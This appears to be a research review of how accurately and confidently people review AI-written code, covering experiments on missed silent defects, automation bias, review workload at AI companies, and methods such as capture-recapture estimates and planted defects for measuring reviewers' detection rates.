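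The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right thing to test. One participant noticed that the example supplied with a task did not test whether the function ignored capital letters, tested it, and saw the function fail. Others relied on the agent to think of cases. One copied the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. An agent that overlooked refunds when writing the code may also overlook them when writing the tests.

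These categories depend on what people typed and on the researchers' judgement. Someone who read every line carefully, found nothing and typed nothing would look as if they had only run the checks. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first in 75% of cases.

### Why thoroughness told more than confidence

Participants handed over 34 of the 43 missed defects with a confidence of 4 or 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence was lower after a miss in both rounds, but the differences are too small to be much use as a warning that a defect remains.

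Participants' steady confidence rating of 4 out of 5 may not have been too high on average. If they correctly solved every task that had no silent defect, 171 of their 214 solutions (80%) were correct. Their main problem, like Anna's in the first section, was poor discrimination, meaning that their ratings did little to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Ratings of thoroughness differed more, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. They also differed within the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed it, four gave both tasks the same rating, and only one said the opposite. (These published counts leave out one person.)

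The two ratings probably behaved differently because they measure different things. People can remember whether they tried three examples or none, so they can tell a careful check from a hasty one. But whether the code meets all the requirements depends partly on cases they never considered, which can't lower their confidence. Finding a defect also gives people a reason to be less confident, since it shows that the agent makes mistakes, and a reason to be more confident, since fixing it leaves one fewer mistake.

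However, participants gave their ratings after the task, and finding a defect may have raised the ratings by giving people a good reason to say they had checked thoroughly. Dissanayake and colleagues also did not report the same comparison for confidence within those 16 people, where confidence might have predicted success a little better than it did overall.

Time spent has a similar problem. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing it. The tasks that took longest also did not have the best results. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the class times task, where one of 12 fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

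The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished people who found the defect from those who missed it. Pauses in typing were a better indicator. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because those who fixed it spent more of their time reading or thinking.

### Learning about a failure

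After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checking in about nine tasks out of ten in both rounds, but it was more successful in the second. In the first round, they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks and recognised it in 11. In the second, they produced it in 20 and recognised it in 19.

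Some participants said in interviews that the results had made them more careful. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Each participant also received the correct function, the silent defect and the obvious defect in the same order in both rounds. Someone who learned that their second solution had failed could have looked harder at the second one in the next round.

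Average confidence on the tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. It matched the results better in the second round only because the results had improved.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failed check during a round may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct function came in between.

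The evidence for this is weak. The 9% comes from six people, who always met the silent defect at the end of a round, when they may have been tired. The explanation also doesn't fit the figures well. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before an obvious one. If the extra care had worn off, the rate should have gone back to about 39%, not down to 9%. Also, the overall rates in the paper imply that participants fixed 14 silent defects after an obvious one, but these two groups contain only 13. If the missing one belongs to the 9% group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

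### Earlier experiments with AI assistants

An earlier experiment suggested that AI help can make people's code worse while raising their opinion of it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while 14 others worked without it. The participants, mostly students, wrote short functions that could easily have security flaws, such as one that had to open files only in the folder "/safedir".

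The assistant's code for this task often only checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". The location "/safedir/../private" passes that check but leads to a different folder, so the code is insecure even though it seems to meet the requirement. Only 12% of the people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of the people without it. The assisted group also did worse on three of the other four tasks. Yet on every task, the assisted group rated its own solutions as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

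The result is less certain than it sounds. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for the number of statistical tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. Its effect across all five tasks fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The evidence about overconfidence also comes from few people. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 for their confidence that it was secure, and those without it gave 2.0. But the 2.0 is the average of only two people, unless the researchers included partly secure solutions in this comparison.

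Other experiments disagree about whether assistants make code less secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write functions for a shopping list. They concluded that Codex raised the rate of severe security bugs by at most 10%, and the assisted students' average rate was lower than the unassisted students'. Codex's suggestions made up about a third of the assisted students' code and contained about a third of the bugs in that code.

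*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) partly repeated both studies with 25 people, nearly all of them students. GitHub Copilot made no difference to security on the easier problem, but participants wrote more secure code with it on the harder one.

A larger experiment with newer models also found no harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 developers who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Among developers whose programs worked, the three groups averaged 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 on a security scale from 0 to 5. The differences favoured AI, mainly because people who used Gemini stored passwords more safely, but they were not statistically significant. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell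 whether it was insecure.

Only one of these later studies tests people's beliefs in a similar way. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) told 44 professional developers that security would count, then had them do one task with Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to get permission to read a Gmail account.

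None of the solutions was fully secure. Of the 44 developers, 8 disagreed that they had solved the task securely when they worked without Copilot, compared with 3 when they worked with it. The difference was in the same direction as in the 2022 experiment, but it was not significant. More developers may also have disagreed without Copilot simply because their program didn't work. Only 10 of 22 got the Gmail program to work without Copilot, compared with 20 of 22 with it.

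These experiments show that people can be too confident with or without AI. They provide only weak evidence that AI assistants make people more overconfident, and they don't show that assistants generally make code less secure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) raises the possibility that assistants are changing how developers habitually think when they review code, but a two-hour experiment can't reveal a lasting change.

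### What developers say they do

In ordinary work, people choose how much to check. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers who used AI several times a day. 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. About one in ten people with up to seven years of programming experience said they thoroughly read every line, compared with half of those with more experience.

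All but one of the respondents (99%) said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The question covered all the code they had ever accepted, and someone who accepts AI-written code every day for a year will probably accept a bug eventually, even if they review it well. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people miss bugs, and developers might give the same answer about their colleagues' code.

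People who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may explain this, but people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes.

The 45% who expected to miss subtle errors seem to judge themselves realistically. Yet most participants in the agent experiment gave high confidence ratings to code with such errors. The two groups were different people, but the contrast is similar to one in Panko's class, where most students stayed confident after learning how common errors were. People may accept that reviewers miss bugs in general and still not apply this to the code in front of them.

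### Why people approve faulty code

AI-written code may be hard to review because it looks right. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that reviewers can often catch a person's mistake because they think differently from its author. A language model writes whatever is most likely to come next, so even its faulty code looks plausible. The test for "/safedir" is a good example. The agent experiment provides little evidence either way, because the researchers chose the defects themselves, and a person could easily have written `<=` instead of `<`.

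The same essay points out that programmers who change a system by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Nothing similar tests whether someone who approves an agent's change has understood it. Latif and colleagues saw signs of this when they watched 14 developers build an application with AI tools and asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written or deliberately read the important code went straight to the right place, and three others could not find it. But two developers who had typed almost nothing were also quick, because the AI had organised the code the way their team usually did. So people may be able to keep track of code they did not write if they already know how it is organised.

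Passing checks are another plausible cause. Despite a warning that the checks covered only the basics, one participant in the agent experiment said of the checks and some further tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". People did much better when a check failed, but the failed check may not be the only reason, because the obvious defects were also cruder, a comment described the problem, and nobody could continue without a pass. To measure the effect of a pass, researchers would have to give some people the same silent defect without any checks.

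Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and do less checking of one's own. It can lead someone to accept a wrong suggestion, such as the billing function, or to overlook a problem, such as the missing test for refunds, because the system did not report it. The bias probably grows stronger when the system is repeatedly right. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

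A persuasive explanation from the AI can have the same effect. A developer in the survey by Latif and colleagues approved a change after a quick look because the AI's explanation listed the unusual cases that the code supposedly handled. The developer said, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me".

These accounts are believable, but neither study compared AI-written code with the same code from a colleague. In the Java experiments, reviewers also missed many errors in code that nobody had attributed to an AI. People in the study of assertions tended to look for a counterexample only after becoming suspicious. That habit could explain many of the errors missed in the agent's code, whether or not people trust AI more than they trust each other.

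People may also be making a reasonable choice to save effort. In the interviews before the experiment, one person said they would not use AI output directly for important work, and another knew they were checking too little and called it a "discipline problem". Little depended on the result of the experiment, so a quick check may have been a sensible use of time even if it let some defects through. In the study by Latif and colleagues, one developer accepted code they doubted because they had already paid for it and didn't want to waste the money, and they planned to fix any bugs later. Someone like this is not overconfident, although their approval looks the same as anyone else's.

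Saving effort explains why people check less, but not why they remain confident, since someone who checks only quickly should be less sure of the result. Participants in the agent experiment said they had checked less thoroughly on the tasks where they missed a defect, but usually still rated their confidence on those tasks at 4 or 5. They seem to have known roughly how much they had checked, but not to have taken it into account when they judged the code.

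## How much is a confident approval of AI-written code worth?

In the agent experiment, participants missed some silent defects, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 when handing over most of these. A manager who receives such a confident approval needs to know how likely the code is to still be faulty. That depends on the share of changes that are faulty before review (p) and the reviewer's detection rate (d) and false alarm rate (f).

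### From detection rates to faulty approvals

Reviewers approve the faulty changes they miss, which make up p(1 − d) of all changes. They also approve the correct changes they don't wrongly reject, which make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the faulty approvals by all the approvals gives the chance that an approved change is faulty. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

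chance that approved code is faulty = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are faulty, and reviewers do as well as the people who judged assertions, catching 49% of the faulty changes and wrongly flagging 26% of the correct ones. They would approve about 15 of the 30 faulty changes and 52 of the 70 correct ones, so an approved change would still have a 23% chance of being faulty, compared with 30% before review.

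A reviewer who believes they catch 80% of faulty changes expects to approve 6 of 30 faulty ones rather than 15, and thinks only 10% of the approved changes are faulty.

These figures only illustrate the reasoning. The detection and false alarm rates come from an experiment with short assertions, and the 80% and the 30% are assumptions, though the 30% is not absurd. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), an AI reviewer found something to report in 31% of the company's changes of under 50 lines and in 84% of those over 1,000 lines, though some of those findings were probably minor. The agent experiment would give a similar answer. With its 39% detection rate for silent defects and no false alarms, 21% of the approved changes would be faulty.

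The people who judged assertions were as sure of their wrong verdicts as of their right ones, so a confident approval from them was worth no more than a hesitant one. Confidence would be useful if reviewers were surer of their right approvals than of their wrong ones. Suppose they made about 50 right approvals and 15 wrong ones, and felt sure of 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 12% of the sure approvals would be wrong, compared with 64% of the unsure ones. A colleague who reread only the 14 changes that reviewers were unsure about approving would see 9 of the 15 faulty ones.

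### What a second reviewer adds

Many companies would respond to these numbers by asking for two approvals. The benefit depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes.

| Second reviewer | Faulty changes approved by both | Correct changes approved by both | Share of approvals that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 52 | 23% |
| Makes mistakes independently | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| Always agrees with the first | 15 | 52 | 23% |
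| Misses the same faults but rejects different correct changes | 15 | 38 | 29% |

An independent second reviewer halves the number of faulty changes that get through, but also rejects 14 more correct ones. A second reviewer who always agrees with the first adds nothing. In the last row, requiring a second approval makes the outcome worse, because the second reviewer's additional rejections are all correct changes.

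Reviewers' judgments at work are probably somewhere between independent and identical, because some faults are hard for nearly everyone to find. Kaufman and Murali published separate rates for five functions, and people rejected between 10% and 82% of the faulty assertions about each one, with an average of 49%. If two people judged each assertion without consulting each other, 35% of the faulty ones would get past both, compared with 26% if every function had the average rate. About 10 of the 30 faulty changes would then get through instead of 8. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the five functions were not typical.

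The defects that different readers find may overlap less in longer code. In Porter's study at Lucent, inspectors often found no defects in common, perhaps because there were so many places to look.

AI reviewers can share blind spots too. In a talk about practice at OpenAI, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that the company's code writer and code reviewer are part of the same model, so the model might write code that its own reviewer tends to pass. But tools from different companies can flag very different places in the code. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 changes. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93% were flagged by just one of the four tools. That is encouraging, but a flagged place is not always a defect, and the comparison can't reveal faults that all four missed.

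### Fewer faults, and perhaps harder ones

AI models are getting better at writing code, which lowers p. The table shows what happens to 1,000 changes when reviewers keep the same false alarm rate.

| Faulty before review | Detection rate | Faulty changes approved | Share of approvals that are faulty | Faulty changes rejected | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 153 | 23% | 147 | 182 |
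| 10% | 49% | 51 | 7% | 49 | 234 |
| 3% | 49% | 15 | 2% | 15 | 252 |
| 10% | 20% | 80 | 11% | 20 | 234 |

Better code makes approvals much safer even if reviewers do not improve. The last row allows for the remaining faults being subtler, which is plausible because an agent that runs tests before handing over its work removes the faults the tests expose and leaves those they miss. The students in Wen's experiment also missed more faults after training had made a model's programs better at passing simple tests. But even if 10% of changes were faulty and reviewers caught none of them, they would approve 100 faulty changes, which is still fewer than 153.

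The number of changes matters as well. If AI cuts the share of faulty changes to a third of what it was but triples the number of changes, reviewers with the same detection rate approve as many faulty changes as before.

Rare faults may also change how people review. When 3% of changes are faulty, a reviewer with these rates makes 17 wrong objections for every right one. They would probably learn to object less often, which would reduce wrong objections but could also lower the detection rate. Reviewers who rarely encounter faulty changes also have few chances to discover that they miss half of them.

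### How overconfidence adds to the harm

The 15 faulty changes in the example get through because reviewers miss them, and reviewers would still miss them if they knew their true detection rate. Overconfidence causes further harm by affecting the decisions people make after the review.

A reviewer's confidence affects when they stop testing. Suppose another ten minutes of testing would expose half of the faults still in approved code, and each fault that escapes takes two hours to repair later. If the chance of a fault is 23%, the extra testing saves about 14 minutes of repair on average (0.23 × 0.5 × 120), which is more than the ten minutes it takes. A reviewer who puts the chance at 10% expects to save only 6 minutes, so they stop.

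Confidence also affects which tests people skip. Someone who is wrongly sure that a billing function handles refunds has no reason to try a refund, even though that test would correct the mistake. People may therefore do the least checking on the code they have confidently misunderstood.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey of scientists who program, with about 460 usable answers. Respondents' confidence in judging AI-written code had almost no correlation (0.05) with the number of different methods they used to check it. Their confidence was more closely related to their trust in the AI tool (0.33) and to how well they thought they could do the task alone (0.30). The answers are self-reported, and someone who uses one method carefully may check better than someone who uses several carelessly. Still, a reviewer's confidence may reflect their opinion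 of the tool more than how well they checked the code.

An organisation can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If managers think that 6 faulty changes in 100 get past review when the true number is 15, they will probably spend too little on later tests and give too many programs to a single reviewer. They may also respond to failures by requiring a more senior person's approval. In a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, one engineer said their company now required senior approval for all AI-written code, after such code had caused outages (recounted in Woodruff 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). This rule will probably help only if the senior reviewers know the system well.

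People can also rely on each other's checks without realising it. Trębacz says some developers at OpenAI have started to rely on the AI reviewer to verify their code. If the person who signs off on the code assumes the AI has looked for bugs, and the company assumes the person has, their approval adds little to the AI's verdict.

### How much of the code people still read

At the leading AI companies, AI now writes most new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding tool, said in January that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The share was lower elsewhere, at about 30% in early 2026 by the estimate of developers at more than 500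 organisations, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that these percentages depend on what people count, such as whether they include scripts that are run only once.

For reviewers, the total amount of code matters more than AI's share of it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change that people submitted doubled in size within a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers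 at a company that told its engineers to double their number of merged changes. They eventually did, and the load on each reviewer doubled too.

Much of the extra code written with AI agents never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates that agents working alongside a developer raise lines written by 741% but software releases by only 20%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, including review.

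Some companies have responded by having people read less of the code. By May 2026, Meta's automated system had released more than 331,000 changes without waiting for a person to approve them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, paid for by a company that sells AI review tools. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. OpenAI's engineers write that the volume of code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his advice from two years earlier to review every line, but he still wants a person to be responsible for each change.

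It is less clear whether people read carefully when they do review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents in open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same months. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reviewers had grown used to approving agents' work, but can't rule out that the agents had improved. Improved agents could also explain the fall in comments, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on.

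Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a seemingly opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that open-source projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. Both trends could be real if more changes now get a review but each review is lighter. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, and that developer may share any misunderstanding in the request.

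The strongest evidence that reviewers have kept up comes from Chen and Stratton, who analysed records from 655 companies. After a company adopted coding agents, the number of changes rose by 36%, and reviewers spent 59% longer on each one and wrote 39% more comments. The total amount of code rose by 44%, so the average change grew by only about 6%, too little to explain the longer reviews. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. As Woodruff points out, companies that pay to have their engineering work analysed may be more disciplined than most, and the study has no data on outages.

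Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, another company that sells to this market, which look much worse. As its customers' teams used more AI, incidents per change more than tripled and changes merged without review rose by 31%. Chen and Stratton's comparison deserves more weight, because they have nothing to sell and their method makes use of differences in when companies adopted agents. But nobody reports a silent defect until someone notices it, so a steady number of bug reports does not prove that the number of defects is steady.

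### Why a faulty approval may do less damage at work

Review is rarely the only safeguard. At Meta, a change normally also goes through automatic tests and a staged release, in which a small part of the system runs the new code before the rest. Engineers then monitor the change and can quickly undo it. If tests stopped half of the 15 faulty changes in the example and the staged release exposed half of the rest, about 4 would reach most users.

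Like the calculation for two reviewers, this one assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A silent defect like the one in the billing function can pass the tests and doesn't cause a crash during a staged release, so the company may not find out until a customer complains. Extra safeguards help most with faults that cause visible failures. People need to find the others by reading the code or thinking of the right test.

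Since people can't read everything closely, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends matching the checks to the risk, so that a change to the documentation gets far less attention than one that could do serious damage. Meta's experience gives this some support. The changes that its automated system reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, though the system accepted only changes that already looked safe. But risky changes can be hard to recognise. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

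Reviewing code can also be useful when the reviewer finds no bugs. Reviewers learn how the program works, notice designs that will cause trouble later and share responsibility for the result. Someone who has read a change may be able to fix it faster when it fails. These benefits are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't make an approved change more likely to be correct.

Professionals who review their own company's systems may also do better than the experiments suggest. In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer already knew that part of the code in 82.8% of reviews; if companies had picked reviewers at random, the figure would have been 17.2%. The people who judged assertions had never seen the functions. A reviewer who knows the system may remember that it handled refunds wrongly last year, and can ask a colleague what the customer wanted.

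On the other hand, participants in experiments don't have a queue of other changes waiting. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review. Even strong engineers miss serious bugs in systems they know. The bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai had all got past Anthropic's engineers, and when the company ran its AI reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of those bugs. Nobody knows what share of all the bugs the missed ones made up, so they can't provide a detection rate for the formula. To replace the 49% with its own figure, a company would have to count the faults its reviewers missed, including those no customer has reported yet.

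## What makes reviewers find more, or know better what they missed?

A remedy can help reviewers find more defects or judge better how many they missed. Suppose a reviewer finds 40% of the defects in a program and claims to have found 70%. If a tool raises those figures to 60% and 90%, the reviewer finds more defects but is just as overconfident. If a warning instead lowers the claim to 40%, the reviewer finds no more defects but now knows that a colleague should read the code too.

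Experiments often measure only whether reviewers find errors. When Braz and colleagues told reviewers to look for security problems, the share who noticed the leak into the log rose from 3% to 46%. Nobody knows whether those reviewers also had a better idea of what they had missed.

### Telling people how often others fail

The easiest remedy may be to tell people how often others make mistakes. Panko tried this in his second experiment, in which 55 students each built two spreadsheets, a harder version of the income statement from his first experiment and a bid to build a wall of brick or lava rock. Before they started, 28 read in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income statement and 40% on the wall. The other 27 did not see these figures.

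| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of own error, before the work | 37% | 56% |
| Expected chance of own error, after the work | 31% | 43% |
| Income statements with errors | 85% | 68% |
| Wall bids with errors | 52% | 46% |
| Students who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The last row compares only two students with seven. Panko's p = 0.040 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference isn't significant for either task alone. The warning probably helped a little, perhaps because students worked more carefully or checked more, but the experiment can't show which.

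The warning had a somewhat clearer effect on how well students judged their own work. Averaged over both tasks, students without the warning expected errors in 31% of their finished spreadsheets and made them in 69%, a gap of 38 points. For students with the warning, the gap was 14 points. About half of the improvement came from higher estimates and half from fewer errors. The groups' estimates after the work did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.070), but they did for the income statement, where students with the warning expected a 52% chance of error and the others 30%.

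Even so, students who had just read that 80% of people got the income statement wrong put their own chance of error at only 60%, and lowered it to 52% after doing the work. The warning also doesn't seem to have changed how they thought about errors. Both groups put the chance of a mistake in any one cell at about 12.5%, which would make a mistake somewhere in the income statement's 42 cells almost certain. A warning about the average error rate can improve calibration, but it can't help people tell which of their spreadsheets are wrong.

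Confidence rose during the work in both groups, and Panko suspects that catching mistakes makes people feel skilled. He cites a study of ships' officers in a simulator, who repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and grew more confident each time they avoided a collision. Finding three bugs may similarly make a reviewer feel thorough, although it can be a sign that the code has many more.

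### Learning one's own error rate

Feedback tells people how often they themselves are wrong, and other fields provide better evidence that it helps. In one experiment that Panko summarises, people answered a long series of questions and learned after each one whether they had been right. Their overconfidence fell as they went on. In another, people lost their overconfidence after seeing how they had done on five problems that were harder than they looked.

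Panko also describes the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of occupations, which found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get regular and detailed feedback on their errors. Expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see just as many results but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge the game's odds no better than anyone else. People who take up bridge may differ from dealers in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But it is consistent with the experiments, and it could explain why NASA's programmers still overestimated themselves by 25 points after an average of ten years in the job.

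Panko thinks software developers do get such feedback, because inspection teams report their results after each inspection. But the report lists only the defects that readers found, so someone who found six can't learn from it whether the code had seven or twenty.

The participants in the agent experiment learned which of their solutions had failed, but their average confidence hardly changed. Three results may be too few to learn from. To do better, a team could record each reviewer's estimate at approval and compare it with the bugs found later, though some bugs take months to appear and others never do.

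### Estimating what two readers missed

A team can more quickly estimate how many defects are left by comparing what two people found when they read the same code separately. Suppose the first finds 8 defects, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The formula from the first section gives a total of 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found 10 different defects, so 2 should be left. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) set out the same calculation as a table with one unknown cell.

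| | Second reader found it | Second reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader found it | 4 | 4 |
| First reader missed it | 2 | ? |

The second reader found half of the defects in the top row. If they are equally good at finding those in the bottom row, the 2 they found there are also half, so the unknown number is 2.

That assumption fails when some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose a program has 20 defects, and each reader has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the 10 hard ones. On average, each reader finds 10 defects, and about 7 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 15 instead of 20. The readers have found 13 different defects, so they think one or two are left when there are about seven. The estimate can also be too high. If one reader looks for security problems and the other for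 wrong calculations, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will overestimate the total.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections of code with 30 defects, varying how hard the defects were to find and how good the readers were. They found that Chapman's formula was best for deciding whether to inspect code again. It adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 9 × 7 / 5 − 1 = 11.6 in the example. Unlike the simpler formula, it also works when the two lists share no defects. Decisions based on it were better than never inspecting again, but this is a weak baseline, the same one used in the Bosch study. The simulated readers also never influenced each other, whereas real readers may.

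Briand and colleagues tested several such formulas using data from NASA professionals who had read eight requirements documents, which describe in English what a program should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects. For every possible group of two to six readers, the researchers compared the group's estimate with the known total. The estimates were generally too low. With three readers, the best formula's estimate was typically 27% below the true number. For a document with 15 defects, that means an estimate of 11, so a team that had found 10 would expect one more when five remained. Some of the other formulas were closer on average but occasionally far too high, in one case fifteen times the true number. With four or more readers, the better formulas were usually within 20% of the true number.

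By comparison, the Bosch engineers read with a checklist and then guessed what share of the defects they had found, and their guesses had a median error of zero. They read different material, so this doesn't show that guessing is better, but a calculation isn't necessarily more accurate than a reviewer's guess.

Most changes today also get far fewer than four readers, and colleagues who can see each other's comments are not independent. The method is probably more useful for an occasional audit than for routine review. A company could have four or five people separately read a small sample of its changes, then use the result to judge how much its ordinary reviews miss.

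### Planting defects in real reviews

A company can also measure its detection rate by planting defects in real changes, as experimenters do. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding known defects to a program before testing it. For code review, someone could add 10 defects to a month's changes and remove any that are left before the code goes into use. If reviewers catch 6 of the 10, their detection rate is 60%. If they also catch 9 real defects, and real defects are equally hard to find, there were 15 real defects and reviewers missed 6.

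Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones, as a group of software reliability researchers argued in the 1980s. If the reviewers in this example caught only 40% of the real defects, the 9 they found would imply a total of about 22, and they would have missed 13 instead of 6. A company could reduce this problem by planting copies of bugs that its own reviewers once missed.

The method is also imprecise when the numbers are small. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%, so the method suits a whole team over a year better than one reviewer over a month.

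Reviewers who know that defects have been planted may look harder, like the participant in the agent experiment who suspected a trap. That would be good for the code, but the measured rate would be better than the usual one. Planting defects could also give reviewers feedback they normally lack, because they could learn which ones they had missed as soon as they gave their verdict and confidence. The research on feedback suggests that this would improve their calibration, but that is a prediction, not a result from code review.

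### Starting from an AI's review

Many reviewers now see an AI system's comments before they read the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects them. The 29 participants, nearly all working developers, reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. About 70% of these were problems like duplicated code or misleading documentation, which this report doesn't count as bugs.

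For some reviews, the developers had no help. For others, they started from a review by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In a third condition, they started from a review that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written it and listed every planted problem.

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already in the review they received | – | 42% | 100% |
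| Planted problems in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems in their final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review made the final reviews longer but didn't help reviewers catch more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated each problem's seriousness from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the additional ones GPT-4 reported averaged 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, such as a function that wrote hexadecimal numbers in base 8 instead of base 16.

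The likely reason is that developers looked mainly where GPT-4 had flagged problems. They commented on 484 different lines across all the reviews without help, but only 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's review covered 42% of the planted problems, and developers added very little to that. If they had searched as they did without help, and their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, the combined total would have been about 71%.

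With only 24 reviews in each condition, the comparison is imprecise. The results are compatible with GPT-4's review halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. The extra time was not statistically significant either, but there was no sign that the AI saved time.

People who started from the complete review reported nearly all the planted problems, twice the share that people found without help, but their confidence was only 0.3 points higher. Reviewers apparently couldn't tell whether they had found nearly all the problems or only half. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mostly on how well people understand the program, and a list of problems doesn't help much with that.

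They recommend that people read the code before seeing the AI's comments. The experiment did not test this order, but it should prevent the AI's comments from narrowing the search. It would also give reviewers feedback, since every real bug that only the AI found is one they missed.

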